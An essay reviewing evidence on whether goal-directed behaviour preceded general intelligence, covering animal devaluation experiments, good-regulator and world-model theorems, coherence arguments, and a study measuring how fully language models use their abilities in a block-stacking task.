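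Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. Making the food unpleasant reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second, even though the second group also rejected the food. Their pressing had become a habit that the sight of the lever could trigger whether or not they still wanted the food.

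Within one rat's life, then, goal-directed action in the strict sense came before automatic action, the reverse of the order in evolution. It is unclear how far this applies to people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) describes five experiments in which overtraining failed to turn people's actions into habits.

### Which animals pass?

Mice can pass a version of the lever test, but it depends on how they earned the food. Hilário, Clouse and colleagues (2007), in *Endocannabinoid Signaling Is Critical for Habit Formation*, found that mice stopped pressing for a devalued food if getting it had depended on how often they pressed, but kept pressing if it had depended mainly on how much time had passed.

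Rhesus monkeys pass a related test. Málková, Gaffan and Murray (1997) let monkeys eat their fill of one food and then choose between objects that covered different foods. The monkeys tended to avoid objects that covered the food they had just eaten. This shows that they knew what lay under each object, which is slightly different from knowing what an action would cause.

Adult humans usually pass this test, but very young children may not. Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008) taught children to touch two pictures on a screen, each of which played a different cartoon clip, and then showed them one of the clips until it became boring. Children older than about two switched to the picture that played the other clip, while younger ones went on touching both. Toddlers who fail still do many things on purpose, in the everyday sense, so the test may measure something narrower than having a goal.

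Dickinson's other condition, knowledge of what the action does, is hard to meet even for an animal that is plainly trying to reach its food. In *An Approach Through the Looking-Glass*, Hershberger (1986) put chicks in a runway where a familiar food cup moved in the same direction as they did but twice as fast, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. The chicks kept chasing the cup, much as a thermostat would leave a heater on after someone had altered the heater to cool the room.

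Okasha and some other philosophers think this second condition is too strict. An animal might want food, believe that there is food in a certain place and go there for that reason, yet be unable to learn a new connection between its actions and their results. Okasha prefers to call behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible, complex and "intelligent-seeming" that we cannot feasibly explain it without beliefs and desires. But this definition makes it harder to ask which came first, because it rules out finding goals in animals whose behaviour does not seem intelligent.

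Impressive behaviour can also have a simple cause. According to Okasha, experiments suggest that *Portia*, a jumping spider that makes long detours to reach its prey, chooses its direction using a rule of thumb about the horizontal lines it sees. This weakens the contrast Mallatt and colleagues drew between plants and jumping spiders, though a spider that follows such a rule still does more than follow a trail.

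The evidence for birds is less direct. Scrub jays hide food for later, and when another bird is watching they delay hiding it or choose a concealed place. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson argue that only beliefs, desires and memories can explain this behaviour. The observations show that jays adjust to the risk of theft. To show that jays meet Dickinson's conditions, an experimenter would have to change the value of the food or what hiding it achieves.

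Bacteria are not goal-directed in the sense of changing their behaviour when they learn what an outcome is worth. Julius Adler reported in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use. It responds to whatever binds to its receptors, whether or not the chemical is useful.

### One ant, three answers

The broad criterion and Dickinson's can give opposite results for the same animal because the broad one concerns whether behaviour reaches its end point despite disturbances, while Dickinson's concerns what goes on inside the animal to produce the behaviour. Okasha distinguishes both from a third question, asked by evolutionary biologists, about what advantage led the behaviour to evolve.

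Biologists may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha doubts that bees want this, since their nervous systems are too simple. The explanation is about natural selection, which favoured bees that behaved this way.

These questions can have different answers for the same behaviour, as with an ant infected by a parasite called the liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip. This makes a sheep more likely to swallow it, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. The ant reliably reaches the same end point, so its climb may count as goal-directed in the broad sense. But it can do this without any idea of the top of the grass, so the climb may well not be goal-directed in Dickinson's sense. The climb also makes the ant less likely to survive, so the evolutionary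 advantage goes to the fluke.

Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as an agent pursuing survival and reproduction only if its traits mostly work towards that one end. The ant doesn't meet this condition, but most organisms do, presumably including the earliest bacteria. Goals of this third kind could therefore be about as old as natural selection acting on whole cells, but we can infer very little from them about what those cells could do.

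### Do animals have general intelligence?

Arcades in the United States used to let customers play tic-tac-toe against a chicken, which almost never lost. Halina explains in *Kinds of Intelligence* that a computer chose the moves, and the chicken had learned to peck a switch when a light flashed. Even if the chicken had chosen the moves, winning at one game would have shown only a narrow skill.

A raven can reach food hanging on a string by pulling up a length with its beak, stepping on the string to hold it, and repeating this. If the raven has never seen food on a string before, it has achieved its goal in a new situation, which Halina treats as the sign of general intelligence. But she warns against dividing animals into intelligent ones and mindless machines, because inborn tendencies and simple learning by association help build flexible behaviour. If she is right, intelligence probably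 didn't begin at a single moment.

Psychologists have also looked for Spearman's general factor, *g*, in animals. Matzel, Han and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way, telling smells apart and avoiding an unpleasant stimulus. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to do the same on the others, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in their results.

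Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed such studies in *The Evolution of General Intelligence*. They found the results consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but thought researchers still had to show, especially in primates, that the statistical factor reflects a real general ability. They also suggested that many specialised skills are learned and then become automatic with practice, much as lever-pressing does in an overtrained rat.

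The review appeared with replies, including *General Intelligence Does Not Help Us Understand Cognitive Evolution* by Shuker, Barrett and colleagues. They objected that *g* is a statistical abstraction, calculated from differences between individuals, and that it cannot show whether the mechanisms in an animal's mind are general or specialised. This is close to Chollet's point about physical fitness. Mice might differ in general health or in how calm they are during tests, and either could make the same mice do well at everything.

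Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?*, combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on pairs of cognitive tests. The average correlation was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they considered fairly weak support for general intelligence.

The two results are closer than they look. Even if five tests had nothing in common, the largest factor found by the usual method would account for at least 20 per cent of the variation. If all five tests correlated at 0.185, it would account for (1 + 4 × 0.185) ÷ 5, or about 35 per cent, which is only slightly less than the 38 per cent in the mice. An animal's results on different tests seem to be related, but we can predict little about how a mouse will do with smells from how it does in a maze.

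Neither result measures how many things a mouse can learn. The raven is better evidence of breadth, but only of a little.

### Tomasello's stages

The psychologist Michael Tomasello combines goals and flexibility in one history. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he begins with creatures like the nematode worm, which move and feed but in his view only react to stimuli. He then describes four kinds of agent, using living animals as models of extinct ones:

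1. Early vertebrates were goal-directed agents. A lizard hunting an insect pursues a goal, attends to what matters for it, and can hold back when conditions are wrong.
2. Early mammals were intentional agents. A squirrel can consider several possible actions and their likely results before choosing one.
3. Early great apes were rational agents, which understood why things happen and could reflect on their own decisions.
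4. Early humans were socially normative agents, which formed goals together and held one another to shared rules.

Tomasello's first stage is stricter than the broad criterion but looser than Dickinson's. It excludes bacteria, but a lizard could qualify without passing the devaluation test. At each later stage, animals that already have goals gain a more flexible way of pursuing them. On this account, goals came before wide competence, and the two then developed together.

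The weak point is the use of living animals as stand-ins for extinct ancestors. Lizards and mammals have been evolving for equally long since their common ancestor, so a modern lizard's abilities may differ from that ancestor's. Scrub jays are also hard to place, because birds did not descend from mammals. If jays plan as squirrels do, planning either evolved twice or is older than mammals.

### The order under each pair of definitions

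| What counts as having a goal | General intelligence as coping with some new tasks | General intelligence as a shared factor in test scores | General intelligence as human breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting for disturbances | Goals first, unless adjusting already counts as intelligence | Goals first | Goals first |
| Passing Dickinson's tests | No clear order | No clear order | Goals first |
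| Having traits that serve survival and reproduction | Goals first, with the same exception | Goals first | Goals first |

The first row is the most secure, because steering by chemicals is probably billions of years older than any animal that could learn to pull a string. It is not secure if one accepts Trewavas's definition, under which a steering bacterium was already intelligent.

Under Dickinson's criterion, the evidence for goals and the evidence for modest general intelligence come from many of the same animals, including rodents and primates. If rodents and primates inherited both abilities from their common ancestor, which lived perhaps 90 million years ago, each ability is at least that old, but we still would not know which is older. The lever test makes the two particularly hard to separate, because a rat that passes has already learned to press a lever, which nothing in its species'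 past prepared it to do.

If the common ancestor of rats and humans could already act for an outcome it valued, then strictly goal-directed behaviour came before the broad intelligence of humans. Even if rats and primates evolved this ability separately, evidence from rhesus monkeys suggests that primates had it long before humans existed.

If one trait appeared before another, that is weak evidence that it caused the other. Flagella are at least as old as bacterial chemotaxis, and nobody thinks general intelligence developed from them. Animal brains also did not develop from the chemotaxis system that steers *E. coli*. Briegel and colleagues report that eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes animals, do not have that system. Human white blood cells crawl towards chemicals that bacteria release, but they use different proteins to do it.

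## Does general intelligence develop out of simple goal pursuit?

Simple goal pursuit is far older than general intelligence, but it could have led to general intelligence only if something made goal-pursuing systems more broadly competent. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection did this. Animals that could reach an outcome despite more kinds of obstacle survived and reproduced better, so evolution kept producing animals with more general ways of reaching outcomes.

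Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the thermostat and move on to animals. A digger wasp follows something like a recipe for stocking her burrow, though she may be able to drop a step that keeps failing. A spider might have 50,000 neurons to control everything it does, so its method of spinning a web is probably close to a recipe too. A beaver has a much larger brain. If its dam leaks, it might look for any means of stopping the leak. If the first twigs it picks up are rotten and snap, it might expect similar twigs to snap and fetch different ones. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are speculating about beavers, and that some insect may be able to adapt in the same way.

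They compare this progression to the difference between a driver who memorises turns, such as a sharp left at the petrol station, and one who learns a street map and works out her own routes. Suppose a town has 20 places to visit and 40 streets. The first driver has to memorise all 380 (20 × 19) possible trips from one place to another, while the second has to learn only the 40 streets. If a street closes, the second driver can work out a way round it, but the first has to relearn every trip that used it. However, someone who only drives to work and back needs to memorise just two trips, so learning the map would be a waste of effort.

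Natural selection cannot favour a trait for a benefit that comes only much later, so the argument works only if extra flexibility is useful at every stage. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a mouse's brain uses more energy than a spider's. If flexibility brought no benefit until it reached the human level, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's.

This is good evidence that moderate flexibility is useful to mice, but for other organisms its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. Spiders manage with small brains and bacteria find food without predicting anything, so they may gain little from being more flexible.

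### What did Fabre's wasps do?

Writers usually use the digger wasp as an example of rigid behaviour, as Russell and Norvig do. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the story to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879.

Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times while the wasp was inside her burrow. Each time, she dragged it back to the entrance and went down alone to check again. Other wasps in the colony did the same.

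Fabre then tried wasps of the same species in a colony some distance away. After two or three repetitions, the first wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow. Her neighbours also learned to do this, some sooner than others. The next day, in another place, he found wasps that were fooled every time.

Other writers left out the colony that learned when they retold the story. In 1931, H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described the forty repetitions but added that an American sphex wasp had eventually taken her prey straight in. Wooldridge, an engineer, left out the American wasp in a 1963 book about the brain. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter then made Wooldridge's version famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks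 intelligent.

Keijzer found that later experiments, the last published in 1985, also gave mixed results. Many wasps stop checking after a few trials, and there are sometimes practical reasons to check again.

Yudkowsky and Soares report that the wasps in the second colony behaved as though they could learn from experience. But they allow that an inherited rule for skipping steps could have produced the same change. A wasp with the rule "after three interruptions, drag the cricket straight in" would not need to predict anything. They also suggest that the stubborn wasps may have been fairly flexible in general but had a blind spot in this situation. Either way, Fabre's results make it hard to give the species a fixed place between thermostats and beavers.

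### Is reasoning the easy part?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a similar lesson from how long evolution took. His 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" notes that single-celled life appeared billions of years ago, vertebrates about half a billion years ago, humans only in the last few million years, and writing in the last few thousand. Brooks concluded that the hard part was moving around in a changing world and sensing it well enough to survive, and that reasoning, language and expert knowledge must have been fairly simple to add once animals could do that.

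People may underestimate how hard it is to perceive and move because they do both without effort. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, includes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's warning against assuming that whatever is easy for us is objectively easy.

But how long something took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it was to evolve. Reasoning may have come late because its benefits outweighed its disadvantages for few animals, not because it was difficult to produce. Insects also pose a problem for Brooks, because they have perceived and acted very well for hundreds of millions of years without developing anything like human reasoning. He could answer that reasoning is easy to add but rarely worth having. In that case, perceiving and acting lead to reasoning only when an animal's circumstances also make it worthwhile.

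AI has not followed Brooks's order either. In Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, GPT-5 did much better at mathematics than at visual processing, and it learned algebra without first learning to move around a room. This is some evidence that perception is hard, but it also shows that a machine can learn to reason without mastering perception first. However, GPT-5 learned from text written by people, who could already perceive and reason.

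### Does a first step lead anywhere?

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that people often mistake success at a narrow task for progress towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term coined by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to believe that all work on computer intelligence lies along one continuum ending in AI, so any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

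The comparison is awkward as biology, because the people who landed on the moon were descended from tree-climbing primates. But they did not get there by climbing taller trees, so an ability found in ancestors need not be a smaller version of one that their descendants develop later.

Mitchell gives three examples of systems that people described as first steps: Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Deep Blue supports her point, because its skill at chess didn't carry over to anything else. GPT-3 is a worse example, because its successors were broader. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 in most of the abilities Hendrycks and colleagues tested. But GPT-3 could already attempt many kinds of text task, so it was not a narrow system that later became general.

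The evidence therefore favours Dreyfus and Mitchell's view that getting better at a single task is not progress towards general intelligence. A thermostat that keeps a room nearer its target temperature is no closer to doing anything else. The human body contains many similar control processes, such as those that regulate water in the blood, and each still performs only its own function.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing when they say that coping with more kinds of obstacle can lead towards generality. Although they call thermostat-like processes "just the first step in the journey to full-fledged steering", which sounds like the first-step fallacy, they don't claim that improving a thermostat would be enough to produce full-fledged steering, because it would still lack prediction, search and learning.

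### Does a good regulator need a model?

Regulation might seem to require prediction, because a system could hardly control something well without knowing how it behaves. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to have proved this. They concluded that to regulate its owner's survival successfully and efficiently, a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

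Their theorem concerns a regulator, a system and an outcome that depends on both. They call regulation successful when it makes the entropy, or randomness, of the outcome as low as possible. Suppose a room is cold half the time and warm half the time. Heating a cold room makes it comfortable, as does leaving a warm room alone. The proof then has three steps:

1. Suppose the regulator always leaves a warm room alone but heats a cold room only 90 per cent of the time. The room is comfortable 95 per cent of the time and cold the rest, so the entropy is about 0.29 bits.
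2. If the regulator always heated the cold room, the room would always be comfortable and the entropy would be zero. In general, if a regulator sometimes takes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it can lower the entropy by favouring the outcome that is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore never does this.
3. An optimal regulator might still choose at random between two heaters that work equally well. That choice is unnecessary, so the simplest optimal regulator takes one fixed action in each state.

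Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because each state of the system determines what the regulator does. In this example, the model is just the rule "heat if cold, otherwise don't".

The title therefore claims more than the proof shows. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models, although they consider these "unnecessarily complex". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof also assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. A regulator that just copied that state as its output would count as a model, even though it had not worked anything out. Even a regulator that takes the same action in every state can count, such as a heater that is permanently on in a house that always needs heating.

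Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, likewise objects that this definition of a model is too permissive, because it covers systems that do not use one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still cites the theorem for the claim that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature, but denies that this makes the thermostat conscious.

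Conant and Ashby also thought that correcting errors after they occur, as a thermostat does, was a "primitive" form of regulation. When a cow's blood cools, its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its skin detects the cold before its blood cools, and its blood gets warmer instead. This is better control, but it may not require prediction. A thermostat with an outdoor sensor could do much the same with the rule "if it is cold outside, turn on the heater".

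Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a different theorem that applies to every good regulator. They call a regulator good if, from a suitable starting point, it can keep things within an acceptable range indefinitely. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer can list the outside conditions that could occur with it while regulation continues. The observer can then treat this list as the regulator's beliefs, which change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new information.

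By this standard, even a doorstop has a model. It has only one internal state, so it always "believes" that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, and this "belief" never responds to evidence the way a detective's beliefs do. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a model can be trivial, and that good regulation alone does not show that a system has a useful one.

Wentworth asks when a regulator would have to store a model. The regulator is like a caretaker who inspects a building in the morning, takes notes, and gets a request from the tenants in the evening. She needs to note very little if they only ever ask her to turn the heating up or down, but if they might ask for almost anything, her notes have to preserve everything she saw that could affect how she should respond.

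Wentworth shows that varied requests force her to keep a model of the building. If the requests are varied enough, and she must respond as well as possible while keeping her notes as short as possible, the notes must contain exactly the probabilities she should assign to each possible state of the building.

### Which goals require a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. The term "world model" has several meanings (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They show that anyone who knows what a sufficiently capable agent would do for each goal can work out these probabilities.

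They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, that it has at least two actions available, and that the probabilities never change.

The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

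In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose a boiler lights on 70 per cent of attempts, but we don't know this. A robot must choose one of two buttons to press, then try the boiler ten times. It achieves its goal if it presses the left button and the boiler lights at most *r* times, or if it presses the right button and the boiler lights more than *r* times. We repeat the bet with different values of *r* and record which button the robot presses.

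| *r* | Chance of lighting at most *r* times | Chance of lighting more than *r* times | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect robot switches buttons between *r* = 6 and *r* = 7 only if the boiler's chance of lighting is between about 65 and 74 per cent. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the range would narrow to about one percentage point. We can repeat this for every action and outcome until we have a complete model, without looking inside the robot.

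An imperfect robot may switch in slightly the wrong place, which makes the estimate less accurate. If *p* is the true probability, *n* is the greatest depth of goal the agent can handle, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the boiler, *p* is 0.7. If the agent always has at least 90 per cent of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.1), the error is at most 0.068 at a depth of 101 and 0.022 at a depth of 1,001. Even if it has only 1 per cent of the best possible chance, the error is at most 0.065 at a depth of 10,001. An agent that sometimes achieves very long goals must therefore reflect the environment accurately, even if it usually fails.

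The agent can still know little about rare events. If a boiler explodes once in a million uses, an agent with δ of 0.1 and a depth of 1,001 could be wrong about that probability by nearly fifty times its true value. Richens and colleagues note that less capable agents may need only a sparse model that covers the more common events.

At a depth of one, the formula sets no limit on the error because it divides by zero. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model. If one switch lights the boiler more often than another, such an agent only has to know which switch is better. It would press the same switch whether the chances were 90 and 20 per cent or 50 and 40 per cent, so we can't infer either number from its choice.

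A more basic reason the theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat is that nobody can give it all these goals. Turning the dial sets a new target temperature but can't make the thermostat bet on what a boiler will do. A bacterium that steers towards food has the same limitation. The theorem wouldn't imply that a system had a world model even if the system had pursued one goal for billions of years.

### Does the model lead to general intelligence?

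Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They gave agents different amounts of training and tried to recover a model of the environment from each agent's choices. The models were more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still worked well as long as the agent did well on average.

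The original theorem covers only agents that act without randomness and always know the state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and environments they can only partly observe. The result therefore still holds for an agent that randomises, although its choices may give a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also proved that the agent needs to succeed at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

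The result challenges Brooks's view that "the world is its own best model". Brooks thought agents could produce all intelligent behaviour by sensing and acting, without learning explicit representations of the world. Looking around can save an agent from remembering where everything is, but it can't show the agent what would happen after an action it hasn't yet taken, which is what the theorem concerns.

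However, the theorem does not show that the agent has an explicit representation or uses one to plan. Richens and colleagues say only that the agent's policy contains the information. A huge table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, just as a table of moves can play perfect tic-tac-toe. An outside observer could use the table to make predictions, but it would be misleading to say that the table itself predicts anything.

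Richens and colleagues suggest this result could help explain how general abilities develop. An agent under pressure to succeed at a variety of simple tasks has to acquire a world model. It could then use the model for tasks it never trained on, as the driver with a map can find a new address. The proof requires success at only a small set of either-or goals, but in principle the resulting model contains enough information for any task in that environment.

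To use the model this way, the agent also needs a way to search it for a good plan. A driver may know every street and still not be able to work out a route. The model may also be of limited use if the environment changes. In a house where the pressure gauge reading and the radiator temperature always rise together, an agent could achieve every goal without knowing whether one affects the other. It would need to know this if someone disconnected the gauge. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

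Richens and colleagues propose that imagination, causal reasoning and an understanding of other minds could have emerged from simple goal-directed behaviour. Other researchers attribute such abilities to particular pressures, such as living in complex social groups. Richens and colleagues reply that an animal might have faced simple choices it had to get right the first time or die, and that succeeding would have required a world model.

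But the theorem shows only what such an animal would have to know if it succeeded. It does not show that any animal faced enough of these choices, or that natural selection could produce an animal able to make them well. The goals are simple only in that each sub-goal is easy to state. An animal would have to combine many sub-goals in different ways, which keeping a steady temperature or swimming towards food does not require.

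## Can a system be generally intelligent without having goals?

Goals could have helped general intelligence to evolve without being part of what general intelligence is. The claim of conceptual priority is that they are part of it. Although Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence mentions goals, they allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any objective, or without wanting to use its intelligence to affect its environment. They set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

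That is a good reason for testers to ignore intelligence without goals, but it doesn't make such intelligence impossible. Calling it "unobservable" also seems too strong. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and an engineer can tell by examining its structure or by dropping it. Similarly, we could look inside a system that has no objective, or give it one and see what it does. Such a system would score low on Legg and Hutter's measure if it ignored rewards, however able it was.

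Legg and Hutter also quote a definition that makes goals essential. The psychologist J. Drever held that intelligence is present where an animal or person is aware, "however dimly", that its behaviour is relevant to an objective. Legg and Hutter say this is similar in many ways to their own definition, but it is stricter. A huge table of answers could count as intelligent under their definition but would fail Drever's test, because a table isn't aware of anything.

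### The child who doesn't care about the puzzle

Raven's progressive matrices are a common intelligence test. As Legg and Hutter describe it, each problem shows a short sequence of shapes, and the test-taker picks the shape that best continues the pattern. In an online discussion of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, one participant raised the case of a child who completes the test without any particular interest in it. The child's answers still seem to be evidence of her intelligence.

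The child presumably has goals, such as pleasing her teacher or getting outside to play, so she isn't an example of intelligence without any goals. But solving the puzzles matters to the tester and not to her. Her case separates three things that people often run together:

- She has an ability if she would succeed when she tried, and she keeps it while she is asleep.
- She has a task if someone else has decided what counts as success.
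- She has a goal of her own if she would work towards something without anyone asking her to.

Motivation and ability can exist separately. A child who loves puzzles may be bad at them, and a calculator can do the sums people type in without having a goal.

Test scores depend on both ability and effort. Suppose a child solves 30 of 60 puzzles to be polite, but solves 45 when her teacher promises a longer playtime. Her ability has hardly changed, so the lower score partly reflects how little she cared. Tests on animals have a further problem, because a rat that fails may be unable or unwilling to do the task, or may not know what the experimenter wants.

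Some participants in the discussion thought it would be more useful to define intelligence by mental processes, such as planning and abstraction, than by results. The two kinds of definition can rank agents differently. Suppose traders will do business only with someone who is plainly too simple to cheat them. The simpler of two agents would then rank higher by results because it makes more money, but most people would still call the other more intelligent.

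If intelligence consists of mental processes, the bored child is intelligent regardless of what she wants. Planning requires a goal only in the sense that a plan is always for something, and the planner doesn't have to want that thing. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in through the kitchen window without wanting to burgle the house.

### Does coherent behaviour imply a goal?

Another argument for linking intelligence with goals starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. For example, a man might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and be willing to pay 10p to swap a drink for one he prefers. If he starts with tea, he will pay for cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, and end up 30p poorer with the drink he started with.

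Economists have proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. This means we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always chooses the action with the highest average utility. Some people concluded that a sufficiently intelligent AI, which would not waste resources as the tea-drinker does, must be pursuing a goal.

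Rohin Shah disputed this in "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" (LessWrong, 3 December 2018). He argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches left or right at random ten times can produce 1,024 possible sequences. If we assign a utility of 1 to the sequence it actually produced and 0 to the other 1,023, the robot has maximised utility, but nobody would say that it was trying to achieve anything.

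The construction works because it assigns utility to whole histories. No utility function fits the man's swaps if utility can depend only on which drink he ends up with, but one does if utility can depend on everything that happened, because he may just enjoy paying to change drinks. Coherence therefore implies a goal only if we first restrict what a goal can be about. McGregor and colleagues' theorem that every system behaves optimally under some description leads to the same difficulty.

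A commenter on Shah's post replied that real, general intelligence does require goal-directed behaviour, because physical resources are limited. A system could in principle have an arbitrary response for every possible history, but it would have to store all those responses. 300 yes-or-no observations allow 2³⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anything that copes with so many situations must therefore use a compact rule, and "do whatever leads to this result" is very compact.

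Shah pointed out that someone could still build the twitching robot, which needs only a source of random numbers. However, the robot isn't intelligent, so it doesn't refute a claim about general intelligence. Shah agreed with the broader point insofar as it was an argument about economic efficiency. The commenter thought any remaining disagreement was about how far a capable system could depart from goal-directedness, and how much this would harm its performance.

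The commenter also compared a system without coherent goals to one that understands mathematics but thinks 2 + 2 = 5, an error that would be hard to keep separate from everything else the system knows. Shah answered that this is a reason to expect coherent beliefs, which are different from goals. A weather service's forecasting program, for example, may contain a consistent account of tomorrow's weather without aiming to make it sunny. The program also uses a compact set of rules, so compact rules don't all have to be goals, even when resources are limited.

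The researcher Katja Grace later argued that coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards goals. An agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards, so if it can recognise this and change itself, it has a reason to become more consistent. Suppose a software agent repeatedly books a train, switches to a flight, pays a cancellation fee, and then switches back. If it wants to save money, it has a reason to settle on one. The twitching robot has no such reason, because it has no standards to fall short of. Grace's argument explains how weak or conflicting goals might become stronger, but it doesn't show that a system without goals would acquire them.

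### What two kinds of training do to a language model

Large language models are the best available test of the conceptual claim, because they can do many kinds of task and it is unclear whether they have goals. Developers usually train them in more than one way, and the test depends on which kind of training we consider.

In prediction training, the model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If it assigns 1/8 to the one that actually comes next, its error is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise that probability. If it rises to 1/4, the error falls to 2 bits.

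The training text is already written, so the model's predictions can't affect what comes next, and training doesn't reward the model for steering events towards an outcome. But people with goals wrote much of that text, and keeping track of those goals helps the model predict it. If a character in a story has hidden a key from her brother, the model can use her aim to predict what she will say when he asks about it. The model can represent her goal without sharing it, just as a homeowner can represent a burglar's goal.

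Reinforcement learning on tasks teaches a model to act in ways that lead to success. The model produces its own attempts, and what it writes affects what happens next. For example, it might make eight attempts to repair a program, two of which pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25. A simple training method would make the two successful attempts more likely, in proportion to the 0.75 by which each beats the average, and the other six less likely, in proportion to the 0.25 by which each falls below it.

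In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent perceives its reward. During this kind of training, the score usually goes to the program that adjusts the weights, and the model may never see it. Training therefore favours behaviour that succeeds, but the model need not represent success as a goal. As with Adams's rats, reward may produce either a goal-directed action or a habit.

### How fully do models use their abilities?

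Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate what a model can do from how far it uses that ability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. Based on how accurately the model measures blocks when that is its only task, it should be able to average 17.4 cm, but its towers average 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual improvement over random choice divided by the improvement it should be capable of, which is 1.8 ÷ 2.4, or 0.75. A model that measured less accurately and could average at most 16.8 cm would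 score 1 for building the same towers.

The experiment took place in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. For a 10 cm block, the typical error was 1 cm, so averaging four readings would reduce it to 0.5 cm. There were four main tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities measured separately |
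|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Find the two tallest blocks and stack them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distractions | The same three, plus building |
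| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. They used 10,000 simulations per setting to estimate how well each model would have done if it had fully used its abilities.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

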